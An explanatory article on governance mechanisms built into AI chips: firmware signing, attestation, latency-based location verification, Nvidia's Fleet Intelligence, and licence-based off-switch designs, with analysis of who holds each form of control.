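# Who Controls Governance Mechanisms Built into AI Chips

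## What chip-based governance is and what it means to control it

Chip-based governance means using features inside AI chips, the processors on which firms train and run AI models, to reveal where and how those chips operate or to restrict what they can do. It is also called on-chip or hardware-enabled governance. An export regulator might use such a feature to check whether a shipment of chips has stayed in the country that bought it. Two rival governments might use one to hold each other to a limit on the size of AI training runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines these mechanisms broadly, to include features in the network cards and switches that link chips together, as well as software-only changes where a chip already has suitable security features. Some mechanisms would therefore need a new generation of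 hardware, while others could be added to chips that customers already own.

Each mechanism lets someone learn about another party's computing or stop it. Who holds that power depends on choices that chip makers and governments have only partly made.

### Why chips are a point of control

AI development draws on data, algorithms and computing power, and only computing power depends on scarce physical objects. Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it and send it abroad, but a developer who wants chips has to buy, ship, power and cool them. O'Gara and colleagues put a typical frontier training system at more than 100,000 H100s, which are data-centre chips from the American firm Nvidia. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs use enough electricity for outsiders to detect them, and that regulators can count a run's arithmetic operations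 as a rough measure of what the resulting model can do.

Few firms can supply such chips. Nvidia dominates their design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to Ansari, Samsung and Intel were the only other cutting-edge chip manufacturers in 2023. A rule aimed at these chips would also leave nearly all other electronics unaffected, since high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced that year.

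This leverage may not last. Developers have begun to train models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Ansari estimates that these trends could erode the leverage by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are one researcher's reading of the literature, but it is hard to dispute that the trends weaken the leverage.

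### Firmware, signing keys and attestation

A smartphone shows how this works. Firmware is the low-level software that controls how a device's hardware behaves, and a phone installs new firmware only if the phone's maker has approved it. The maker holds a signing key, which is a very large secret number, and builds a matching public key into every phone. To release an update, the maker computes a short digest of the file and uses the signing key to turn the digest into a signature. The phone recomputes the digest and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has altered even one character of the file, the check fails and the phone discards the update. The public key can check signatures but cannot produce them, so extracting it from a phone doesn't help anyone forge an update. Many phones also reject older firmware, so an owner can't go back to a version that lacked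 some restriction.

The phone's owner has the right to use it, but only the holder of the signing key can decide what software it will run.

AI chips work in much the same way. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) describes secure boot on Nvidia's H100, which allows the chip to start only with verified firmware. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a separate controller made by Microchip anchors this process on some boards, and several small processors inside the Nvidia chip then start in turn on authenticated firmware. Much of that firmware normally reaches customers in Nvidia's routine driver releases. Even specialists cannot see parts of the sequence, because the handoff between components happens inside the chip, so the study relied on an Nvidia engineer's post in a developer forum for the order of events. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a security design for Huawei's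 Ascend chips, describes a similar arrangement in which the maker embeds a key during manufacture and a start-up check confirms that the firmware bears the maker's signature.

Attestation works in the opposite direction, with the chip using its own secret key to sign a statement about its identity and the firmware it is running. Someone far away can check the signature and conclude that the statement came from a genuine chip in a known state. This conclusion depends on trusting the maker, who installed the key and vouches for it. Google already uses such a system to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

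Engineers built these features mainly for cloud computing, where customers want assurance about machines that somebody else runs, and not to restrain an owner with physical access to the chip. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in a 2024 report that the H100's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### Reporting, permitting and disabling

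Some mechanisms report information about a chip. They may establish its location by measuring the delay in its replies to distant servers, or count the operations it has performed. The report does not prevent anything by itself, and a person or an institution decides whether to act on it, for example by imposing a fine or refusing a shipment.

A mechanism may instead let the chip run only while it holds a current operating licence, a signed permission that somebody must renew. Businesses already sell hardware on such terms. RAND compared its licensing proposal to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them.

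Disabling a chip means stopping it when it would otherwise work, through either a firmware check or an off-switch wired into its circuits. Licensing overlaps with disabling, because a chip that needs a licence stops if nobody renews it. A chip that stops only when it receives a shutdown order keeps running if nobody acts. Some designs slow the chip instead of stopping it. Under RAND's proposal, an expired licence would cut a chip to 1% of its computing performance.

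A system that reports a chip's location can also be extended to disable the chip with little new engineering. Some researchers have proposed "region locking", which would switch off a chip's functions whenever the system could not verify its location. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal licence check that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year, to existing chips that have certain fairly common security features. A customer who accepts a chip that only reports its location is therefore also trusting whoever can change its firmware later.

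### Five kinds of control

The question "who controls the chip?" has at least five answers, and different parties may hold each.

The firms that design and manufacture the chips control the hardware. They decide which circuits a chip contains, which public keys are permanently stored in the silicon, and whether the chip includes a governance mechanism.

Whoever holds the firmware signing key controls a chip's firmware. For Nvidia chips, that is Nvidia. The key holder can repair, add or weaken governance mechanisms on chips it sold years ago.

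The licence authority is the person, firm or body whose signature makes an operating licence valid. For AI chips, this role is still largely hypothetical, and the proposals don't settle who would fill it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a licence key renewed by "the manufacturer (or a regulator)", two options that differ greatly in political terms.

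Someone also receives the data that these mechanisms collect. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who the verifiers would be, why anyone should trust them and how they would keep the information secure. They propose collecting only limited information, such as whether a training run has crossed a threshold or snapshots of the model, and never the model's training data.

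Finally, someone sets the rules on which countries may receive chips, how large a training run may be, and when a licence lapses. A legislature or a group of treaty states can do this without holding any keys, as long as the key holders obey it. In some newer designs, such as FlexHEG (a proposed open design whose rules can change after sale), approving a new set of rules is a technical step that requires its own signatures.

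These kinds of control depend on one another. If the licence check is in firmware, the firmware signer can remove it, so the licence authority's power lasts only as long as the signer cooperates. If the check is built into circuits with a fixed public key, the firmware signer cannot change whose licences it accepts, because the chip's designer has already chosen. A government that holds no key can also try to compel a firm that does. Bernabei and colleagues recall the 2016 San Bernardino case, in which the FBI demanded that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid a private party to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, so the question of whether a government may compel a company in this way remained open.

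### The 2024 reports and what exists now

The US Commerce Department asked for comment on technical features of this kind in October 2023, when it revised its export controls on AI chips. The two reports that developed the idea into its current form came out in 2024.

CNAS proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, it held a current licence. CNAS argued that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sold chips with many of the necessary parts, and that the hard problem was securing those parts against an owner determined to defeat them. It estimated that the work would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. In the meantime, it suggested using firmware updates to add an early form of licensing to chips exported to places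 with a high risk of smuggling, and then introducing chips on which tampering would leave lasting traces for inspectors to find. The report rejected secret monitoring and back doors. It asked the US government to reward cooperative chip firms with promises about future access to export markets.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, developed two schemes. Offline Licensing is the licensing proposal already described. Fixed Set would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips, so that buyers could not combine small batches into a machine for frontier training. RAND cautioned that nobody yet knew how to keep such mechanisms secure on chips held by an adversary.

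Two years later, Ansari examined how much of this engineers could deploy. The study sorts 20 governance mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. The mechanisms regulators can deploy today are outside the chip. They can use cloud providers' billing records, electricity monitoring, trade data, physical inspections, cloud account closures, ordinary export controls and legal reporting duties. The study rates mechanisms in or on the chip as less ready.

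| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location tracking by software timing | Near-term |
| Attestation using existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that could withstand a hostile state | Requires research and development |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches built into the hardware | Requires research and development |
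| Remote disablement | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
| Networking limits built into the chip | Speculative |
| Joint cryptographic control by several parties | Speculative |

The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of published work, not the result of expert elicitation, and Ansari took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. Secret or proprietary projects may be further along. The firmware-only licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that a weak version of licensing could arrive well before a robust one. A later survey, *Beyond Training* (2026), covers the governance of models in use, not of training. It seems more optimistic because it finds a deployable commercial basis for 15 of its 20 mechanisms, but it acknowledges that these 15 hold up unevenly against determined adversaries, and cryptographic verification lags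 there too.

### The dilemma

Without enforcement, rules about AI chips may be close to empty. US export controls depend on officials being able to learn who uses a chip after its sale, catch diversion through third countries and stop barred customers from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide none of this, and CNAS reported in January 2024 that smuggling was already under way. International agreements are in a worse position because a developer who suspects a rival of cheating has reason to cheat first. O'Gara and colleagues describe how everyone may then race although nobody wanted to. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argues that a state or coalition can impose safety rules only if it can assure others that no credible effort to flout them would succeed. Inspection after the fact is a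 poor substitute, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy. Enforcement might even widen trade, since Washington would have less reason to restrict sales to third countries if sellers could reliably locate their chips and deactivate any that turned up in a forbidden country.

Enforcement may let a government or a vendor switch off other people's computing. The more a country's hospitals, banks and ministries depend on AI chips, the more a withheld licence would resemble a blockade, and the buyer could do nothing about it, because neither money nor engineering talent can produce a valid signature without the key. Ansari calls such concentrated authority a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works by consent and cannot shut down a reactor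 remotely. American allies are suspicious too. France's AI Commission objected that even President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which contained no off-switch, would reinforce American dominance. Enforcement could also defeat its own purpose if buyers turned to other suppliers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that badly calibrated chip-security rules could erode the trust that the American position in semiconductors depends on.

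Any firm able to sign firmware could already ship an update that cripples its chips, so the danger exists with or without governance. Licensing adds to this power by making cutoffs lawful and routine. A crippling update would be a conspicuous act of sabotage against paying customers, whereas a licensing authority only has to decline to sign a licence.

Requiring several parties to sign together is the obvious way to limit that power, but it is the least developed item on Ansari's list. Nobody has built a prototype, and proponents have not settled how the parties would manage their keys, what should happen when one of them does not respond, who would choose them, or how much delay their approval would add.

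## Location verification and who receives the data

Export papers record a chip's declared destination, but a buyer can resell the chip after it arrives. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true figure is uncertain because investigators know only about the diversion they detect. Satellite positioning is a poor way to find the chips. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that GPS signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and that an owner can fake them. The leading alternative is to time a chip's reply to a message sent over the internet.

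### How a timed reply limits distance

The method needs a landmark, a server whose position the verifier knows. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with the secret key it uses for attestation and returns the signature. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, then checks it. The owner can't prepare an answer in advance because the number is new each time, and a computer next to the landmark can't answer for the chip because it lacks the chip's key.

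Since no signal travels faster than light, the elapsed time limits how far away the chip can be. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* between the chip and the landmark must satisfy:

*d* ≤ ½ × *v* × *t*

The factor of one half accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for a distance of up to about 100 km.

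Suppose a customer says that a chip is in Singapore, and the chip answers a Singapore landmark in 8 milliseconds. The chip is then within about 800 km of the landmark. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least about 26 milliseconds. A cautious verifier might allow for microwave links, which carry signals at close to the vacuum speed of light, and count 150 km per millisecond instead of 100. The chip could then be up to 1,200 km away, but it still couldn't be in Shenzhen, because a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds.

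The clock also runs while the chip computes its signature. If that takes 5 milliseconds, it adds 500 km to the limit on the chip's distance. The landmark could subtract a standard allowance for signing, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then make the chip appear closer than it is.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply proves very little. A slow router, an indirect cable route or software that waits before replying can all make a chip seem farther away. If the Singapore chip answers in 30 milliseconds, it may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Singapore on a congested network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore warns that a long delay is not evidence that a chip has left a forbidden region, and recommends placing honest landmarks close to where chips should be. A landmark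 in Shenzhen would catch only smugglers who didn't delay their chips' replies to it.

A workable rule therefore has to require the owner to show that the chip can respond quickly to an approved landmark. Repeated failure gives officials a reason to investigate. The rule is hard on honest owners with poor connections unless there are landmarks nearby.

A chip's response time to one landmark, a server at a known location, gives only a maximum distance, and the area within that distance may cross a border. A chip that answers a server in Hanoi in 3 milliseconds is within 300 km of it, but China is less than 200 km from Hanoi. O'Gara and colleagues describe combining the delays from several landmarks to estimate a position, which matters most near such borders. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports tests in which 167 landmarks from RIPE, the European internet registry, placed an older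 Nvidia chip, a V100, within 270 km of its declared site. The method placed a newer B200 to within 44 km. These results cover only two chips, and the scheme's full checks require the machine operator's cooperation.

### Ways around the check

A smuggler could leave a relay computer in Singapore to receive the challenges. The relay cannot sign them, so it has to forward each one to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for a signed response. The added delay reveals that the chip is farther away.

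Copying the key out of the chip would be a much better way to fake its location, because a cheap computer in Singapore could then answer as if it were the chip. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the die, where extracting it would take highly specialised tools. A state might make that effort, though a smuggler with a few dozen chips probably wouldn't.

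Sources also seem to disagree about whether an owner can make replies faster. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could shorten response times with fast interconnects and dark fibre, which is cable already in the ground that no carrier is using. Both claims can be true, because a private cable cannot beat the physical limit but can beat an estimate based on ordinary internet routes, which are slow and indirect. If a verifier assumed 60 km per millisecond because that fitted normal traffic, a chip in Shenzhen that replied over a direct line in 26 milliseconds would seem to be only 1,560 km away. Using the physical limit instead prevents this error but makes the circles larger.

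Avellar and Grunewald point out that an adversary who controls a landmark can falsify the timing directly, without touching the chip or the network.

Finally, a chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection. The method gives no information about chips in a warehouse or on a ship, and a smuggler may never reconnect a chip. A missing response is informative only if someone has a record of where the chip should be. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want a central registry that ties each chip to a site. Building one would be difficult because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

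### The prototype and the cost

Someone has already built a prototype of this for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary", and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that it used servers from Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service. Neither account names the builder or gives the accuracy achieved. The prototype is good evidence that existing chips can take part in a timed exchange, but it doesn't show how well the method would work against an owner who tried to cheat.

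The estimated costs are small for this industry. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald now give a higher figure of under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. According to Transformer, that range assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Renting cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, might reduce the annual cost.

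Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timed replies with the alternatives in their report *Tracking AI Chips*. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only timed replies and physical inspections qualified. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario.

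The result is strong within the model, but changing the inputs millions of times doesn't test the assumptions that all the scenarios share. Feldgoise himself said that timed replies have serious limitations and that inspections are still useful for follow-up. Researchers also disagree about the other options. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective. Under these requests, an owner must send a chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two. CSET, however, found that inspections by post fell short on security.

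In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved filling a site with non-working replica servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Inspectors could detect such replicas by asking each chip to sign a cryptographic challenge, which a replica cannot do.

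### Whose servers and whose key

Every location check involves a party that runs the landmarks, a party that vouches for the chip's key, and a party that sees the result. One organisation or several could fill these roles. The chip maker normally vouches for the key, but others can time the replies and check the signatures. The 2026 tests used RIPE's landmarks, which belonged to no chip maker, and identified each chip by a previously recorded physical fingerprint instead of the maker's key. This form of identification is weaker, but it also works on rented chips whose attestation features the customer can't reach.

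Avellar and Grunewald assign most of the work to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, which would write the firmware, supply the keys and run the landmark network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces American export controls, would periodically ask exporters or customers to start a check. This suits an agency with a small budget, but BIS would rely on measurements from a company that profits from the sales under investigation.

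Whoever runs the landmarks can also distort the result in either direction. An operator could report a short delay for a chip in Shenzhen, as long as the chip sent a valid signature. It could also report long delays for a customer who had done nothing wrong, and the customer could dispute them only with measurements from someone else's landmarks.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, see company control of the data as a protection against government surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund, which advocates for the bill, says companies would receive the data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits what the government sees by letting the company decide what counts as credible.

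### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built the closest thing to a working system. In December 2025 it announced an optional, customer-installed service for monitoring large numbers of its chips. The company presented it as a maintenance tool for spotting overheating, idle hardware and failing parts. The software could read data but not change how a chip ran, and Nvidia added that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Chinese regulators had already questioned the company about such features.

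According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. The announcement did not explain the method.

The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A customer installs a software agent on each server, and the agent sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the agent checks a chip's integrity by collecting measurements of the chip's state, which the chip signs using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand.

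Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence agent* is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can read, change and reuse its code, and customers can save a sample of its output to see what it would send. This is a safeguard against hidden collection on the customer's machine, but outsiders still can't see how Nvidia stores, combines or shares the data. Open code also does little to stop a dishonest customer, who controls the server and could run an altered agent that sends false readings. Only the parts of the output that the chip itself signs would resist this tampering.

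Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide limits attestation in Fleet Intelligence to the Blackwell generation and later. Chips of the earlier Hopper generation run the agent without attestation, so they don't sign anything for the service. They include the H100, the model used in a demonstration of timed location checks.

It is also unclear how Fleet Intelligence determines location today. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses communication delays, which fits the official's earlier account. Nvidia's technical introduction describes "compute zones", groups of machines that the customer has enrolled at the same site, but no timing measurement. If the recorded location is only what the customer entered, the signature proves that a genuine chip exists but not where it is.

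On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (specialist firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* (Business Standard) quotes the company as saying the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress the next day about how its chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the measures departed from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

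Nvidia gave no start date and did not specify how auditors would confirm locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also has not disclosed a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The 100,000 figure is the number of chips the tool covers, so it can't show whether the tool has caught any diversion.

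A service that Nvidia introduced as optional became mandatory for a class of foreign customers in less than a year. A seller imposed this requirement while the Chip Security Act was still a bill.

### What location leaves out and what the collector learns

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia full-time, and even a perfect location check would find nothing wrong. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. The Commerce Department responded in November 2026 with rules on remote access. Those rules depend on cloud providers knowing their customers, and better timing measurements would help little.

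If Nvidia learned through the service that some of its chips were in China, it could not switch them off, but it could probably work out how they got there, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out. BIS has few investigators, so the data is mainly useful for deciding where they should look first.

How much the collector learns depends on the system's design. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that a timed check would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with a chip, or even exactly where it was. That is a fair description of a system that only sends the chip a challenge and times its reply. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how busy the chips are, how much power they draw, how they are connected, which software versions they run and what errors they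 produce. From this data Nvidia could estimate how much capacity a cloud company has and whether its business is growing. Nvidia originally promised that customers would control what they sent, but it is unclear how much choice remains for firms that have to use the tool.

An accidental leak suggests how useful this kind of data could be to outsiders. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found that operators had left a different Nvidia monitoring tool open to the public internet. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Lava could see the exact models of more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations, and that nearly 60% of the GPUs were idle at that moment. Lava also found 32 export-controlled B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. It cautioned that this did not prove a violation, because a customer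 can route traffic through China from hardware elsewhere.

Investigators could have mistaken those 32 addresses for proof of smuggling. A foreign neocloud could be wrongly suspected in the same way if its replies arrive late or its agent stops reporting. Nvidia sees the data first, decides whether the neocloud's explanation is good enough, and can refuse to sell the firm any more chips.

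## Operating licences and off-switches

Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a cloud firm it suspects, but the firm keeps the chips it has already bought. To let chips be stopped remotely after sale, a designer might add a circuit that shuts the chip down when it receives a signed "off" command. CNAS, RAND and later designers instead chose a chip that stops by itself unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run.

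### Why an "off" command is not enough

An "off" command works only if it reaches the chip. The owner of a smuggled chip can disconnect it from the internet, filter its incoming traffic or keep it in a shielded room, and it will keep running. The sender also needs to know which chips to address, and nobody knows where the smuggled ones are. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore uses a deadman's switch, which stops the chip when its connection is cut, much as a train stops when the driver lets go of the handle.

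Stopping AI is much easier where somebody on site is willing to do it. Michael Vermeer, a co-author of RAND's 2024 chip report, says in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping it within a single building "could be trivially easy", because someone can pull the plug. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also lists unplugging a data centre as an emergency measure, which outsiders could probably confirm from the site's power draw. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI off-switches with the systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. Plant operators want those systems to work, whereas a chip's off-switch has to work against an owner who would like to defeat it, in a building that inspectors may never find.

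If chips stop by default when their licences expire, any failure between the chip and the licence authority also stops honest users. A severed cable or a slow official would halt a hospital's chips as well as a smuggler's. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore contact but also delays a deliberate shutdown.

### The licence cycle

Petrie's design has no central lock. It scatters thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip, and each one goes through the same cycle independently:

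1. When the chip receives power, the block sets its usage allowance to zero, and the part of the chip that it controls cannot work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number. Cryptographers call this a nonce, meaning a number used once.
3. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to the licence authority, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authority approves, it uses its signing key to produce a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
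5. The block uses a public key built into its own circuit to check the signature, and confirms that the licence matches its current nonce.
6. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
7. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it lets through. At zero, it blocks further operations until a new licence arrives.

Here the chip sends the random number, or nonce, and the licence issuer signs it, whereas in a location check the server sends the number and the chip signs it. In both cases the number prevents old messages from being reused. If a licence said only that a certain chip may run, the owner could save the file and reuse it indefinitely. Because each new licence must contain a fresh nonce, an old one won't work. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one from an earlier licence at about 1 in 10²⁵, even after some 36 trillion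 licences. Nobody has to trust the owner, who can deliver or delay the messages but can't forge them.

The allowance counts operations and the block contains no calendar, so a licence meant to last three days at full load would last six days at half load, and a chip left idle with the power on would keep its allowance indefinitely. When the authority stops signing, it knows how much more work a chip can do but not when the chip will stop.

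When a chip loses power, its allowance resets to zero. This helps against theft, because a thief has to unplug a chip to move it, and the chip then can't compute until someone signs a new licence. But after an ordinary power cut, every chip in a data centre would also need a new licence before work could resume.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

If a chip has only one licence check, an attacker has to defeat only that check. Petrie wants the attacker to have to defeat thousands of licence-checking blocks on each chip. Each block therefore also performs a small but necessary task, such as adding numbers or steering packets of data left or right. If even a few of these tasks fail, the chip's results will be wrong, so an attacker has to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

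An attacker might try to bypass the licence check by disturbing the chip's voltage at that moment, but this is unreliable against even one circuit. They could also use a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and rewire individual circuits. According to Petrie, the most common kind is too coarse for the features on current AI chips, and the attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip.

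The blocks take up little space. Each is mostly a signature-checking circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that comes to at most 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

A single logical flaw in a block design copied 10,000 times could defeat every copy. Petrie therefore proposes putting several independently designed kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different signature methods, including ones that should resist quantum computers, and others would not use public-key cryptography.

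Combining blocks that use different kinds of cryptography protects a chip if one kind is broken, but some kinds require more people to handle secrets. A block that uses public-key cryptography contains no secret, so the people who make it gain no power to sign licences. In one alternative, somebody writes a secret 256-bit key into each block before the chip is sold, and the licence authority keeps a copy. Anyone else who kept a copy could approve licences for those blocks, though they would still have to defeat the other kinds of block to use the chip.

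Petrie is mainly concerned about a secret private project that has about $1 billion and is trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips. Withstanding a state that possesses the chips is a more ambitious goal. The case for the design is based on the known limits of such attacks, not on tests of manufactured chips. By June 2026, Petrie and Peter Drotos had put a version of the block architecture in a public code repository. Ansari considers the redundancy a strength but notes that the blocks are spread across the chip with no sealed boundary to protect them. For demanding uses, Ansari favours putting the controls in one processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, although that creates a single point of failure.

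### The firmware alternative

Petrie had already published a faster and weaker design, the firmware licence check in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Each licence is a small signed file that contains a chip's identity number, a licence number and a quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

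The firmware checks that the file names the right chip, that its licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the signature is valid. It then stores the licence number in memory that the owner can't easily alter, and counts down. This design doesn't normally need a nonce, because the chip's record of past licences prevents reuse. But without one, an owner who expects a cutoff can save unused licences and run on them after the regulator stops issuing more. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed proof that the chip has used its old licences before they send new ones. In the later design, stockpiling files is pointless because the blocks accept a licence only with the current nonce.

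The memory may also be a problem. Public documents imply that the H100 has the right kind, but they don't show how much of it is free. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be available. If so, each chip could accept only a limited number of licences in its lifetime, and each licence would have to cover more work.

The advantage is speed. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chip makers could deploy it within a year. Stronger hardware would take two to four years. The estimates are rough because chip details are not public. Petrie compares this with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, which were probably harder to build because the cards had to detect what kind of work they were doing.

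Customers would have to install the update on chips they already own, so Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export applications. Owners would also have to advance the chip's record of the oldest firmware it will accept. Otherwise, they could return to a version without the licence check.

The design is weaker because it depends entirely on a few components. An owner with the right equipment might tamper with the usage meter, the memory or the mechanism that halts the chip. A flaw in one signed release would remain exploitable indefinitely on any chip that was never updated to a later version. Petrie argues that delicate physical attacks are hard to repeat across thousands of chips. That argument probably holds for ordinary smugglers, but it is less convincing for a state, which can afford the equipment and may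 need only a few thousand chips for some purposes.

Petrie hoped that regulators could start with firmware and move to better hardware without changing the licences. The later design makes that harder, because it needs a separate licence for each block's nonce instead of one file per chip. The same office could still approve applications, but its signing system would have to change.

### The key in the circuit

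In the firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of a file that the chip maker signs, so the maker could replace the key in an update. Petrie's blocks prevent this by storing the key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the pattern that the factory prints onto the silicon. Petrie rejected the alternative of writing the key into each chip after manufacture because someone might load the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

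A public key printed into a chip makes the arrangement hard to corrupt but also hard to reform. If a national regulator holds the signing key and its government later agrees to hand control to an international body, that body can't install its own public key in existing chips. It must either obtain the old signing key or wait until owners replace the chips. Even if the regulator hands over the key, it can't prove that it hasn't kept a copy.

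The chip's designer puts the public key into the layout, and the foundry prints it, so either could interfere before anyone outside sees the chip. Petrie allows for more than one public key. If any one of them were enough to approve a licence, an undisclosed extra key would let its holder approve licences but not block them. A chip maker or its government could use such a key to exempt its own chips from a shutdown that applied to everyone else. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips.

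### Who might sign

Petrie leaves open who should authorise chips, mentioning only domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities. Others have suggested that the company supplying the computing power should do it.

A vendor has practical advantages because it already runs servers that deliver updates to its customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips should need periodic authorisation "from the compute provider", and CNAS named the manufacturer as one option. *Near-Term Enforcement* argues against letting chip makers decide, because a company that wants to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer has a conflict of interest, but it would let them distribute licences that a regulator had already signed. Vendors also have little past conduct to be judged by. In *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 column, Sharma finds no widely documented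 case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged disabling chips remotely over an export violation.

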